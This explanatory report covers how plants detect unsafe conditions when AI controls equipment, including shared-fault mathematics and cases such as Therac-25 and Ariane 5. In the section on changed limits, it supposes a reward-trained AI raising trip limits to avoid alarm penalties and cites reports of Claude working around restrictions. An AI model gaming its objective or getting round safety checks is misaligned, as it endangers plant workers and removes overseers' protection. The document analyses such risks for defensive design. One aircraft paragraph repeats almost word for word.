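# Independent detection of unsafe conditions caused by AI in safety-critical industrial systems

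## How industrial plants are kept safe and where AI comes in

Process safety is the branch of engineering that deals with plants whose contents can kill people if they escape, burn or explode, such as chemical works, refineries, gas plants and offshore platforms. Nuclear power stations and electricity grids have their own traditions and regulators, but the reasoning is much the same. Engineers assume that normal operation will eventually go wrong, and they install safeguards for when it does.

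An *unsafe condition* is a state of the plant that will lead to serious harm unless something intervenes. A *barrier* is a technical or human safeguard that detects an unsafe condition, decides how to respond, and acts to prevent or limit the harm. Serious harm here means the harm caused by what Norwegian offshore law calls a major accident. *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, 2025) gives the legal definition as an acute incident, such as a large spill, fire or explosion, that causes several serious injuries or deaths, serious environmental harm or the loss of major financial assets.

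Industrial plants have begun to use AI, mostly for advice or as part of the equipment that runs them. In a few plants, AI now moves valves.

### An invented reactor

This example uses a hypothetical plant and round numbers. A steel vessel holds a chemical reaction that gives off heat. Cooling water runs through a jacket around the vessel, and an AI program adjusts the flow to keep the contents at 80 °C. If cooling stops, the contents warm by 4 °C a minute. At 120 °C, the reaction produces heat faster than any cooling can remove it, and the vessel may burst. To prevent this, the reactor has a *trip*, an automatic shutdown that starts when a measurement crosses a fixed limit, in this case 100 °C. The trip stops the feed and opens an emergency supply of cooling water.

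After cooling is lost, the temperature takes ten minutes to rise 40 degrees, from 80 to 120 °C, where control is lost. Engineers call this the *process safety time*, which is the time from the start of a dangerous deviation to the harmful event if no barrier acts. The trip starts only after five minutes, when the temperature reaches 100 °C. The remaining five minutes have to cover the lag of the sensor, the movement of the valves and the time the emergency water takes to slow the reaction. In a real runaway, the last 20 degrees would take less time than the first 20, because most reactions speed up as they get hotter.

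### The layers of protection

The *control system* is the equipment and software that run the plant in normal operation, including any AI that sets targets or moves valves. Most plants rely mainly on PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controllers. A PID controller uses a formula that compares a measurement with a target and adjusts a valve according to how big the gap is, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. Many plants add advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model of the process to choose the targets. In the invented reactor, the AI chooses them instead. When the control system works well, the other layers do not have to act.

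When a process moves outside its normal limits, an alarm sounds and an operator has to respond. The operator may recognise a cause that no designer foresaw, such as a hand valve that a contractor closed by mistake. But the operator may have only ten minutes to notice the problem, understand it and act, and a serious upset can set off so many alarms at once that the operator misses the important one.

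The *safety instrumented system* acts without the operator. It consists of separate sensors, logic and valves used only to bring the plant to a *safe state*, meaning a condition, such as stopped and cooled, in which the hazard cannot develop further. On the invented reactor, it would have its own thermometer and valves, and a simple rule to shut down above 100 °C, even if that ruins the batch. Plants also have interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. For instance, an interlock can prevent a feed pump from starting while the cooling is off. An interlock can be part of the safety instrumented system or just a few lines of logic in the ordinary control system.

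The last protections are devices that need no software. A spring holds a relief valve shut until the pressure in the vessel forces it open. Containment, such as the concrete building around a nuclear reactor or the wall around a storage tank, limits the damage after something has escaped. These devices are simple, but each protects against a limited range of hazards. A relief valve responds only to pressure, and one that is too small for a runaway reaction will not save the vessel even though it opens on time.

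Ringstad and colleagues, who work on safety technology at the Norwegian energy company Equinor, arrange such safeguards in a "bow-tie". The feared event is at the knot, with barriers that prevent it on the left and barriers that limit its consequences on the right. Some barrier elements are technical (engineered equipment) and others are operational (safety-critical tasks that people perform). Ringstad and colleagues want technical barriers to be independent of failures in other systems "as far as practicable", which leaves much to judgment.

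### Detecting, deciding and acting

Every barrier must detect the unsafe condition, decide that it calls for action, and act. The trip on the invented reactor detects with a thermometer, decides by comparing the reading with 100 °C, and acts through valves. The operator watches a screen, judges whether to act, and presses a button. In a relief valve, the spring does all three jobs at once.

Any of these jobs can fail. A valve can stick, or an engineer can type in the wrong limit. This report is about detection, and when detection fails, the rest of the safety system doesn't act even though it is in working order. If the thermometer reads 80 °C while the vessel is at 110 °C, the logic and the valves both work, but the valves don't move because the reading is below the limit.

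Engineers measure a barrier's reliability by its *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it fails when needed. A *demand* is an occasion that calls for the barrier to work. Suppose the invented reactor loses its cooling once in ten years, and its trip fails one time in a hundred. The reactor will then lose its cooling and fail to trip about once in a thousand years.

That calculation assumes that whatever stopped the cooling has no effect on whether the trip works. This assumption is called *independence*, which means that the failure of one item does not make failure of the other more likely. Independence does not hold in a *common-cause failure*, where two or more items fail from one shared cause, such as a flood that submerges both pumps or a technician who miscalibrates every thermometer. If the shared cause is a software fault, a shared specification or shared data, the event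 is a *software common-cause failure*.

The usual remedy is *diversity*, which means using different physical principles, equipment, software or people to do the same job. For example, a plant might use a pressure gauge to check a thermometer's reading. Diversity reduces shared faults but may not eliminate them, since the gauge and the thermometer may still share a power supply.

### How much the AI can do

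AI can sit almost anywhere in this arrangement, and its position matters more than its type. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the British safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, provides a useful scale with four levels: information, advice, limited control and full autonomy.

At the information level, the AI retrieves or displays material and leaves the interpretation to the operator. On the invented reactor, it might find the cooling pump's maintenance history. Wrong answers are an obvious risk, but Adelard considers omissions and bias substantially harder to spot. Operators can protect against these problems by comparing the AI's output with other sources, if they have the time and experience. Adelard points out that plants may buy AI precisely to work faster or employ less skilled staff, which leaves operators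 with less of both.

An advisory AI proposes an action, such as raising the cooling flow by a tenth, and a person must accept it before anything happens. This approval step may provide less protection than it seems to, because an operator can check a retrieved document against the original but will find it much harder to check the reasons behind a recommendation. Operators also learn to trust the AI on easy cases and then extend that trust to hard ones. Conversely, after enough false alarms from an AI sensor, they may ignore a genuine one.

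At the level of limited control, the AI carries out simple decisions itself within a narrow scope, such as moving a single valve or changing one setting up to a fixed limit. Some human oversight remains. The AI on the invented reactor is at this level. Adelard sees one advantage here, that analysts can list the ways the output can be wrong, such as a flow that is too high or too low. It is harder to predict when the output will be wrong, because it may react sharply to small amounts of noise in the input. A valve may then swing back and forth even though the true signal is steady.

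A fully autonomous system plans complex sequences of actions across several interdependent systems, with little oversight. Adelard thinks it unlikely that anyone could identify every sequence such a system might produce, let alone determine which are safe. A monitor could then react only after the plant entered an unsafe state. Adelard therefore expects full autonomy to be limited to uses with no safety significance, or to places where external constraints restrict what can happen, such as a robot in an enclosed space. It recommends that assurance research first cover the levels up to limited control.

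The scale measures how much an AI can do, which is not quite the same as how much depends on it. A program that only displays information may matter more than one that moves a valve between two harmless positions, if everyone looks at that display in an emergency. Adelard partly concedes this by insisting that information is still an input to operators' decisions.

Adelard's broader conclusion, which applies at every level, is that building sufficient confidence in the AI component itself is "very unlikely to be feasible", so the case for safety has to rest on the system around it. One way to make that case is to show that every possible output is harmless. On the invented reactor, a mechanical stop could prevent the cooling valve from closing below a flow that is always sufficient, however the AI failed. Adelard notes that a random number generator would pass the same test, so the owner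 still has to show that the AI is worth having. Alternatively, the owner can show that other components or people stop the AI's errors from becoming accidents, or argue that the AI removes bigger risks than it adds. The invented reactor has no mechanical stop, so its AI can shut off the cooling entirely, and safety then depends on the barriers.

### AI inside a barrier

Besides being something that barriers guard against, AI can be part of a barrier. Ringstad and colleagues distinguish three roles. An AI can itself be a technical barrier element, such as a program that shuts down equipment when an accident is developing. It can monitor the technical barriers, collecting data from around the plant to check that they are in good condition and to detect unusual combinations of readings. Or it can support people in safety-critical tasks, such as a diagnostic program that helps an operator interpret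 many alarms at once.

The paper sets out a framework and reports no trials, so it does not establish how well AI performs in any of these roles. It does identify a difficulty they all share, which is that plants record enormous amounts of data on normal operation and very little on accidents. A program that learns from plant data therefore has few examples of the conditions it most needs to recognise.

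An AI error in the control system creates a demand on the barriers, while an AI error in a barrier stops it from responding to a demand. The reason for keeping detection separate from control is that one program, or two programs that share a fault, could cause both failures at once.

### What plants use today

The longest-running case of direct AI control is a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, and belonged to JSR before it became part of ENEOS Materials in 2022. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes the program that took over this task, based on a 2026 conference talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS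 Materials. The control-system maker Yokogawa trained the program on a simulator by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and learns which ones earn the best score. For six months the program then only gave advice, and operators typed the settings they accepted into the control system by hand.

The program then controlled the column directly for 35 days without a break, from 17 January to 21 February 2022 (Yokogawa, 2022). In March 2023, Yokogawa (2023) announced its formal adoption after almost a year of testing and reported that it used 40% less steam than manual control. According to Sakura, the AI has now run for more than four years without problems caused by the model. He also told the conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier." Fixed rules limit what it can do, the existing alarms and interlocks stay active, and operators can switch it off.

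This account comes from the seller and its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. If the account is accurate, four uneventful years are good evidence that the AI can control a level through summer, winter and maintenance shutdowns. They are rather weak evidence that the barriers would catch a bad mistake, because nobody reports that the AI ever made one that they had to catch.

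Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several coordinated AI agents were directly controlling acid gas removal at a second, larger site, the Fadhili gas plant that Aramco operates in Saudi Arabia. This process uses a liquid called amine to strip carbon dioxide and highly toxic hydrogen sulphide out of natural gas. In early results, the process used 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, but a detailed evaluation was still under way. The announcement gives little detail on protection, except that Yokogawa connected the agents to its CENTUM VP control system to use the plant's existing safety functions.

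Nuclear operators have been more cautious. The boldest step so far took place on PUR-1, a low-power research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) reported it in July. Computers in Idaho and a cloud service in Virginia calculated movements for an auxiliary control rod and sent them to the reactor, first using an ordinary digital control loop and then a reinforcement-learning model. The aim was only to smooth out small fluctuations in power, and the reactor's own safety systems kept full control throughout.

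American commercial nuclear plants use AI mostly to read documents. Pacific Gas and Electric agreed in late 2024 to install a tool from the start-up Atomic Canyon at its Diablo Canyon plant in California. The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) says the tool is meant to help workers navigate technical documents. In August 2026, Atomic Canyon and three industry bodies made a similar assistant, NIVA, available to the whole US fleet. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* lists Constellation, which runs 21 reactors, among the early users. By October, the operators of most of the country's 94 reactors had taken up some offer of AI, according to an IEEE Spectrum article excerpted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The article says the language models "don't go anywhere near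 power plant operations".

That places them at Adelard's level of information, and they leave every layer of plant protection untouched. Some may not stay at that level. NIVA's developers are working on a troubleshooting assistant. EPRI, the power industry's research institute, leads that module and describes it as help with both diagnosing and resolving problems (EPRI, 2026). If the assistant suggests how to resolve a fault, it will be giving advice.

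In each case where AI moves equipment, the operators say that existing protection stayed in place. For the chemical and gas plants, it is hard to tell how independent that protection is. The AI connects to CENTUM VP, which Yokogawa says has its own interlocks and can also work alongside a separate safety instrumented system. "Existing interlocks" could mean either. An interlock inside CENTUM VP may well take its temperature from the same sensor as the AI, while a safety instrumented system would have its own sensor.

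## How one piece of software can cause a danger and hide it

An interlock that shares a thermometer with the AI can pass every test for years and still fail on the day the AI goes wrong. The argument for this takes five steps:

1. Some of the demands on a barrier arise because the AI has gone wrong.
2. When the AI goes wrong, the cause lies in the data it received, in its code, or in its judgement, meaning what it has learned about the plant and how to run it.
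3. If the barrier detects danger using the same data, code or judgement, the fault that created the demand can also remove the warning.
4. Such a barrier is therefore more likely to fail when the AI has gone wrong than at other times.
5. So its reliability on ordinary days is a poor guide to its reliability on the day the AI goes wrong.

The first step claims only that the AI causes some demands. Others, such as a pump breaking down or a contractor closing the wrong valve, happen regardless of the AI, and a shared detector should handle them as well as its record suggests. How much the argument matters therefore depends on how many demands the AI causes, which the owner of a new system can hardly know in advance. It also depends on how often a shared fault removes the warning, although even a rare fault of this kind can account for most of the overall chance of an accident.

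The last step is easy to overlook because plants test their barriers and the tests look reassuring. Suppose a technician checks the trip on the invented reactor a hundred times, each time warming the thermometer in a bath and confirming that the feed stops at 100 °C. These tests provide good evidence about the thermometer, the logic and the valves. But the control software was working normally during every test, so they provide little evidence about whether the trip would work when that software malfunctions.

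### One temperature reading, from pipe to screen

Suppose the owner of the invented reactor saved money by fitting one thermometer for the AI, the alarm, the trip and the operator's screen. The trip is a few lines of code in the control system.

The thermometer sits in a closed metal pocket that sticks into the vessel. If residue from the reaction coats the pocket, the reading lags behind the true temperature, and everything that uses the reading responds late.

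A transmitter then turns the reading into an electric current. Say a technician replaces the transmitter with one that covers 0 to 200 °C, while the control software is still set for 0 to 150 °C. The software now converts every temperature to three quarters of its true value. When the contents are at 80 °C, the software reads 60 °C, so the AI cuts the cooling until the reading returns to 80 °C, by which time the contents are at 107 °C. The trip, still set to 100 °C, would not start until the true temperature reached 133 °C, which is 13 degrees past the point where cooling can no longer control the reaction. Although nothing inside the AI is broken, one wrong setting has made it overheat the vessel and has also kept the trip from starting in time.

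The signal goes from the transmitter to the control system and then over a network to a data store. The AI may well read from the store, because a database is easier to connect to than a controller. A power failure along this route can stop the AI and the alarm together, but people usually notice because their screens go dark. A stuck network link or data store is worse because it may keep supplying the last good value. If that value is 80 °C, the AI and any alarm program that uses the store will keep receiving 80 °C while the vessel passes 100 °C. A wrong clock can have a similar effect by making an old reading look current. On this reactor, a reading that is five minutes old may be 20 degrees too low.

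The AI and the alarm may be separate programs but still run on the same operating system or use the same software library to average their readings. A fault in that shared software can make the AI cause a danger and the alarm miss it. Duplicate machines do not solve this problem if they run the same code. NATS, the British air traffic control company, kept a backup flight server, but a hidden software fault shut down the first server and then the backup, according to *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023). The outage affected up to 1,900 flights and 230,000 passengers.

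The AI and the trip can also share points of failure outside the cable, such as the specification. If a new recipe runs away at 95 °C and the process engineers still have 120 °C in their documents, the AI and the trip will both use the wrong limit, even if two teams wrote the programs in different languages. Ashmore and colleagues note that writing several versions of a program cannot correct a mistaken requirement.

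Shared training data can have the same effect. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that two "different" models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations. They raise the same concern about two systems adapted from one general-purpose model. Maintenance can also introduce a shared fault that the original design did not have, for instance when the same faulty software update is installed on two separate machines.

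### Wrong data, wrong action and changed limits

The harm a shared point does depends on how the AI goes wrong. In the transmitter example, the AI responded correctly to wrong data. A trip with its own thermometer and transmitter would have stopped the reactor at 100 °C.

The AI can also take the wrong action on correct data. For example, if its training records came from winter, when the cooling water was cold, it may open the valve too little on a hot day. The thermometer accurately measures the vessel warming up, so a trip with a fixed temperature limit will work even if it shares that thermometer. But if the owner had replaced the fixed limit with a program that learned to recognise danger from the same winter records, that program might share the AI's error and classify the warming as normal.

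A separate sensor gives no protection if the AI can change the detection itself. It can do this if it has write access to alarm limits, trip settings or bypasses, which are switches that let technicians disable a trip while they work on it. The trip's own thermometer may then correctly read 110 °C, but the trip doesn't activate because the AI has raised its limit to 130 °C. A program that scores points for production and loses them for alarms will score better with a higher limit, so training may lead it to raise the limit, without anything like malice, if the designers left that setting within reach. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes comparable cases on websites, with minimal real-world impact, in which its model Claude worked around restrictions.

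Changed limits are probably the easiest of these problems to prevent, because the owner can leave out any connection that would let the AI change protective settings. An advisory AI could still recommend a higher limit to an operator, who might agree.

### The Therac-25

The clearest historical cases come from older software without AI. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave cancer patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, some of them fatal. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

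The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much beam current, because a filter in the beam's path absorbed most of the radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. Machines of this type traditionally had electromechanical interlocks to confirm the turntable was in the correct position. AECL replaced many of them with software checks, so the computer that positioned the turntable also checked its position.

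In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and it stopped checking for edits after the first magnet. One part of the program had already set the beam for X-rays, while another part moved the turntable to the electron position.

When the operator turned on the beam, the machine paused and displayed "Malfunction 54", a code that her manual did not explain. The screen showed that the patient had received 6 of the 202 units she had requested. She pressed the key to proceed, as she normally did after a pause, and the same thing happened again. The doctor had prescribed 180 rads, but later simulations indicated that the patient could have received 16,500 to 25,000 in less than a second. The patient died five months later. The software had set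 up the overdose, but it displayed an underdose because the radiation was too strong for the instruments that measured the dose, and it had no warning for that condition.

AECL had already received advice that might have prevented this. Eight months earlier, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the display had shown "no dose" while a patient received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads. A consultant to the clinic recommended a device, separate from the computer, to verify the turntable's position. AECL instead improved the position switches and the software, and claimed that the new arrangement was safer by at least five orders of magnitude. Its 1983 safety analysis had left out programming errors and, without justification, given the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in a hundred billion.

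The most useful evidence comes from the Therac-20, an older model whose software contained the same bug. A physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that fuses blew, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students started using the machine. He traced the fault to the students' unusual ways of editing the treatment settings. The Therac-20 had independent protective circuits that kept the beam off, so the bug was only a nuisance. This comparison is closer to an experiment than accident histories usually offer, although the two machines also differed in other ways.

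Separate hardware is not always independent of software. About thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that where machines still have hardware backups, software often controls them.

### Identical computers

Engineers often add a second computer in case the first one fails. Ashmore and colleagues explain that this offers no protection against a software fault if both computers run identical software with identical inputs, because every copy makes the same mistake. Duplication works fairly well for mechanical parts, since two identical pumps seldom wear out at the same time.

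The European rocket Ariane 5 carried two identical units that measured its orientation and movement, one active and one on standby. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the rocket broke up after about 40 seconds. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a number that grew too large for the 16 bits the program allowed for it. The standby unit detected the error and shut down. Within 72 milliseconds the active unit did the same and sent a diagnostic pattern to the main computer, which treated it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

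The same software had worked well on Ariane 4, which built up much less horizontal speed early in its flight. The specification for the units did not include Ariane 5's trajectory, and nobody tested the units against that trajectory. The calculation that failed served no purpose after lift-off. Both units detected an error, but the designers had planned only for random hardware failures, where it makes sense to switch off a broken unit and use the spare. The same rule therefore shut down two computers with working hardware.

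When a China Airlines Airbus A330 landed at Taipei on 14 June 2020, the self-check itself caused the problem by shutting down all three primary flight control computers. Each computer has two channels, which calculate the same command and compare results. If the results differ too much, the computer shuts down. The channels in the first computer were out of step just as the pilot was using the rudder pedals, so their rudder commands differed by more than the threshold and the computer shut down. Control passed to the second computer and then to the third, but their channels were also out of step, and they shut down too.

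A China Airlines Airbus A330 lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes when three of its computers failed at touchdown in Taipei on 14 June 2020. The pilots used the foot brakes, which did not depend on those computers, and stopped 30 feet from the end of the runway. AeroInside's *China Airlines A333 at Taipei on Jun 14th 2020* reproduces the findings of the Taiwanese investigators. A workshop examination found no fault in the first computer to fail. Airbus had no record of another triple failure at touchdown in 8.7 million flights by this family of aircraft.

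A plant owner would be very happy with one such event in 8.7 million, but no industrial AI will have a record that long for a long time. A fault that needs an equally unusual combination of events could easily stay hidden through four years without an incident at Yokkaichi.

### Can the software check itself?

Programs already check themselves, so a software engineer may reasonably ask why a plant should also pay for separate equipment. Self-checking does help. Ashmore and colleagues describe a 1985 experiment in which Anderson and colleagues tested it on a naval command and control program of about 8,000 lines. The program saved its state before running an important block of code, then tested the result. If the test failed, the program returned to the saved state and tried an alternative version of the block. This method dealt adequately with 165 of 222 potential failures, or about 74%.

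That is a worthwhile gain for an ordinary program, but it left 57 potential failures. The test may also be inaccurate, and the alternative versions receive the same inputs as the original, so a wrong temperature affects them all.

A *watchdog timer* is a simpler device, often a separate piece of hardware. The program has to send it a signal at regular intervals, and if the signal doesn't arrive on time, the timer raises an error and can restart the processor. This catches crashes and endless loops. If the AI on the hypothetical reactor froze, a watchdog could return control of the cooling valve to an ordinary PID controller within seconds. But the watchdog wouldn't detect an AI that calculated the wrong valve position every second, as long as it kept sending the signal on time.

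Self-diagnosis checks the data as well as the timing. A program can reject a temperature of 900 °C as impossible, or raise an alarm when a reading stays exactly the same for a minute, since real measurements always fluctuate a little. It can also check whether its own output has frozen. None of these checks would catch the mismatched transmitter. With the contents at 107 °C, the reading of 80 °C is within range, fluctuates normally and arrives on time. It is also the temperature the AI is supposed to maintain. The AI's confidence estimate would not help either, because the AI would calculate it from the same reading.

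The owner could ask a second AI to check the first. McDermid and colleagues consider a similar idea for general-purpose AI, in which an AI adviser attests to the safety of another model. They think this arrangement is prone to common-cause failure unless the adviser is a different model trained on different data. They argue by analogy with older systems and report no measurements, but their view is consistent with the failure of Ariane 5, which relied on two copies of the same program.

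Sinclair Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, accepts that AI may optimise a plant but writes that autonomous systems "should never become both optimizer and protector" (*Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, 2026). Koelemij would give the AI no permission to change trip settings or shutdown logic, or to bypass safeguards.

Koelemij is partly concerned about deliberate attacks. Someone who tampered with the AI's objective could make it raise the invented reactor's working temperature by half a degree a week. No single change would look suspicious, but after six months the vessel would be running at 93 °C, and the process safety time would have shrunk from ten minutes to less than seven.

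This is one consultant's position, and the article gives no plant data to support it. The rule against combining optimiser and protector follows fairly directly from the five steps above. Koelemij also wants every protection layer to be deterministic, which would seem to exclude the AI barriers that Ringstad and colleagues envisage. The five steps don't justify this second requirement. A protective AI with its own sensors, code and training data, and no connection to the AI that runs the cooling, might share very few of that AI's faults, though the shortage of accident data would still limit it.

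## What shared faults do to the chance of an accident

The effect of a shared fault on the accident rate follows from a basic formula:

*accidents per year = demands per year × chance that the barrier fails on those demands*

On the invented reactor, 0.1 demands a year and a trip that fails one time in a hundred give 0.001 accidents a year.

Now suppose that 5% of the demands come from a software fault that also prevents the trip from detecting the unsafe condition, such as a data store that keeps supplying an old temperature. The trip always fails on those demands, and it still fails on one in a hundred of the others. Its overall chance of failing on a demand is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595, so the reactor averages 0.00595 accidents a year.

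The owner might add a second, identical trip that reads the same data. If the two trips otherwise fail independently, both will fail on one in 10,000 of the ordinary demands. But the software fault still keeps both from detecting the unsafe condition, so the accident rate is 0.1 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0001), or about 0.0050.

| Protection on the invented reactor | Accidents per year | Average time between accidents |
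|---|---|---|
| One trip, no shared fault | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| One trip, blind to 5% of demands | 0.00595 | 168 years |
| Two identical trips, both blind to the same 5% | 0.0050 | 200 years |
| Two trips, no shared fault of any kind | 0.00001 | 100,000 years |

The second trip cuts the accident rate by only 16%, when it should have cut it by 99%. Making the first trip a hundred times more reliable in ordinary tests would reduce the rate by exactly the same amount. The owner would do better to keep the single trip as it is and remove half of the shared faults, which would lower the rate to about 0.0035.

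Experience is unlikely to reveal the problem in time. The shared fault causes 0.005 accidents per reactor per year, so a company with 20 such reactors would have one about every ten years.

### The beta factor

For hardware, engineers usually allow for common-cause failures with the *beta factor* (β), the share of a component's failures that also disable its twin. If each trip has a probability *p* of failing on demand, the chance that both fail is roughly:

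*βp + ((1 − β)p)²*

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If *p* is 0.01 and β is 5%, the result is about 0.00059, six times the figure for independent trips. β values between 1% and 10% are common for hardware.

The beta factor describes faults that two barriers share with each other. In the invented reactor, the trips also share a fault with the software that causes the demand. Each trip's probability of failing on demand is 0.0595, including 0.05 from the shared fault, so the true beta factor is about 84%. An engineer who measured *p* as 0.01 in ordinary tests and took a β of 5% from a hardware table would predict 0.000059 accidents a year, but the true rate would be 85 times higher.

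Choosing a beta factor for software is hard because software faults don't develop gradually like wear and corrosion, both of which many plants have records of. Ashmore and colleagues note that IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, requires an analysis of common causes. However, the standard gives no general formula for combining the techniques that protect against software faults.

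### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

The owner could ask two teams to write the trip software separately instead of duplicating one program. Software engineers call this N-version programming. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) models why such programs may fail together even if the teams never speak to each other.

Their model gives each demand a difficulty, which is the chance that a program chosen at random from all those the teams might have written would fail on it. Averaging the difficulty over all demands gives the chance that one program fails. If two teams work separately, the chance that both programs fail on a particular demand is its difficulty squared. The average of these squares is:

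*chance that both fail = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty*

The variance measures how much difficulty differs between demands. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all demands are equally hard, so the two programs fail together at least as often as independence would predict, and usually more often.

Suppose two programs each have a 50% chance of failing on 1% of demands and never fail on the rest. On the invented reactor, these hard demands might be losses of cooling while the vessel is filling, when the liquid has not yet reached the thermometer. Each program fails on 0.005 of all demands. Both fail on a quarter of the hard demands, which is 0.0025 of all demands. This is a hundred times the rate if their failures were independent, which would be 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025. The rate is higher because the first program fails only on hard demands, and on those the second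 has an even chance of failing too.

The second program still halves the failure rate if either program can stop the reactor. Some plants instead use three programs and a majority vote, so that one faulty program cannot cause a needless shutdown. In this example, voting does not reduce the failure rate, because the chance that at least two of the three programs fail on a hard demand is one half, the same as for a single program.

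Eckhardt and Lee's model treats both programs as products of the same kind of team. In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended it to programs developed by different methods, where a demand that is hard for one method may be easy for the other:

*chance that both fail = (mean difficulty for A × mean difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties*

The covariance is positive if the same demands tend to be hard for both methods. It is zero if failures are independent, and it can be negative, which makes joint failure less likely than under independence. If 1% of demands are hard for method A and a different 1% are hard for method B, the programs will never fail together. If half of each method's hard demands are also hard for the other, both programs will fail on 0.125% of all demands.

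This is the mathematical case for diversity, but the owner still has to find out the covariance. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) says that the 1989 model shows benefits under quite plausible assumptions but doesn't help quantify them for a particular system. Testing could supply the number, but showing with 95% confidence that both programs fail together less than once in 100,000 demands would take about 300,000 realistic demands without a joint failure. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) says that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at the much higher reliability that life-critical software needs.

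### A complex system with a simple backup

Littlewood and Rushby found a way around this problem for one type of design, in which either of two channels can bring the plant to a safe state. Channel A is complex, and channel B is simple enough that it might have no design faults. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Its primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. It was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is much simpler and hard-wired.

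The usual question is how often B fails, but Littlewood and Rushby ask how likely B is to have any design fault. Both channels can fail on the same demand only if A fails and B has a fault. Some demands are harder than others, but whether B has a fault stays the same from one demand to the next. A demand that defeats A is therefore no more likely than any other to find a fault in B. This gives an upper bound:

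*chance that both fail ≤ (chance that A fails on a demand) × (chance that B has a design fault)*

If an assessor put the chance of a fault in Sizewell's secondary system at 1%, the two systems together would fail on at most one demand in 100,000. The true figure would probably be lower, because even a faulty secondary system works on many demands. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, has since extended the approach to a secondary system that is only "quasi-perfect".

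The multiplication is valid only if the assessor knows both probabilities. In practice they are estimates, and one mistake can make both too low. For example, an assessor who relies on a hazard analysis that overlooks a type of runaway reaction will be too optimistic about both channels. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with a more cautious calculation. They leave out hardware failures for simplicity, so engineers have to add them.

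Shared sensor processing can also undo the benefit of separate channels. Littlewood and Rushby attribute an Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in October 2008 to a poor algorithm for removing spikes from sensor data. The algorithm had no diverse backup.

They also apply their reasoning to aircraft designs in which a simple monitor checks a complex system. The hypothetical reactor would be similar if an AI controlled the cooling and a simple temperature trip had its own sensor. The AI could then be as complicated as the owner liked, because nobody would have to estimate how its mistakes correlate with the trip's. The owner would only need to know how often the AI creates a demand on the trip and how likely the trip is to have a design fault.

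### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In the 1980s, some engineers planned safety-critical systems on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

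After each program passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. They compared 241 results per test with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. They estimated that the million tests represented about 20 years of real use.

Each of the 27 programs was reliable on its own: six never failed, and the worst gave the right results on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

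Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. A program could check whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Shared faults appeared across both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer shared several with other participants. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct.

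Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise rather than a disciplined development process. They also objected that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that a six-page specification left little room for diversity. In their later study, which used six programming languages and a 64-page specification, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance.

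In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no sign that the UCLA group had tested for independence statistically. They also argued that the longer specification reduced diversity by telling programmers which algorithms to use. In a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, a team that included one of the critics ran the same kind of test and also rejected independence.

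The NASA result is the strongest support for Knight and Leveson's finding, because it makes the finding hard to attribute to careless work by two classes of students. It doesn't establish how well professional teams would do. Ashmore and colleagues point out that the experiments on N-version programming they reviewed used students or hobbyists, whose work may differ from software developed to aircraft standards.

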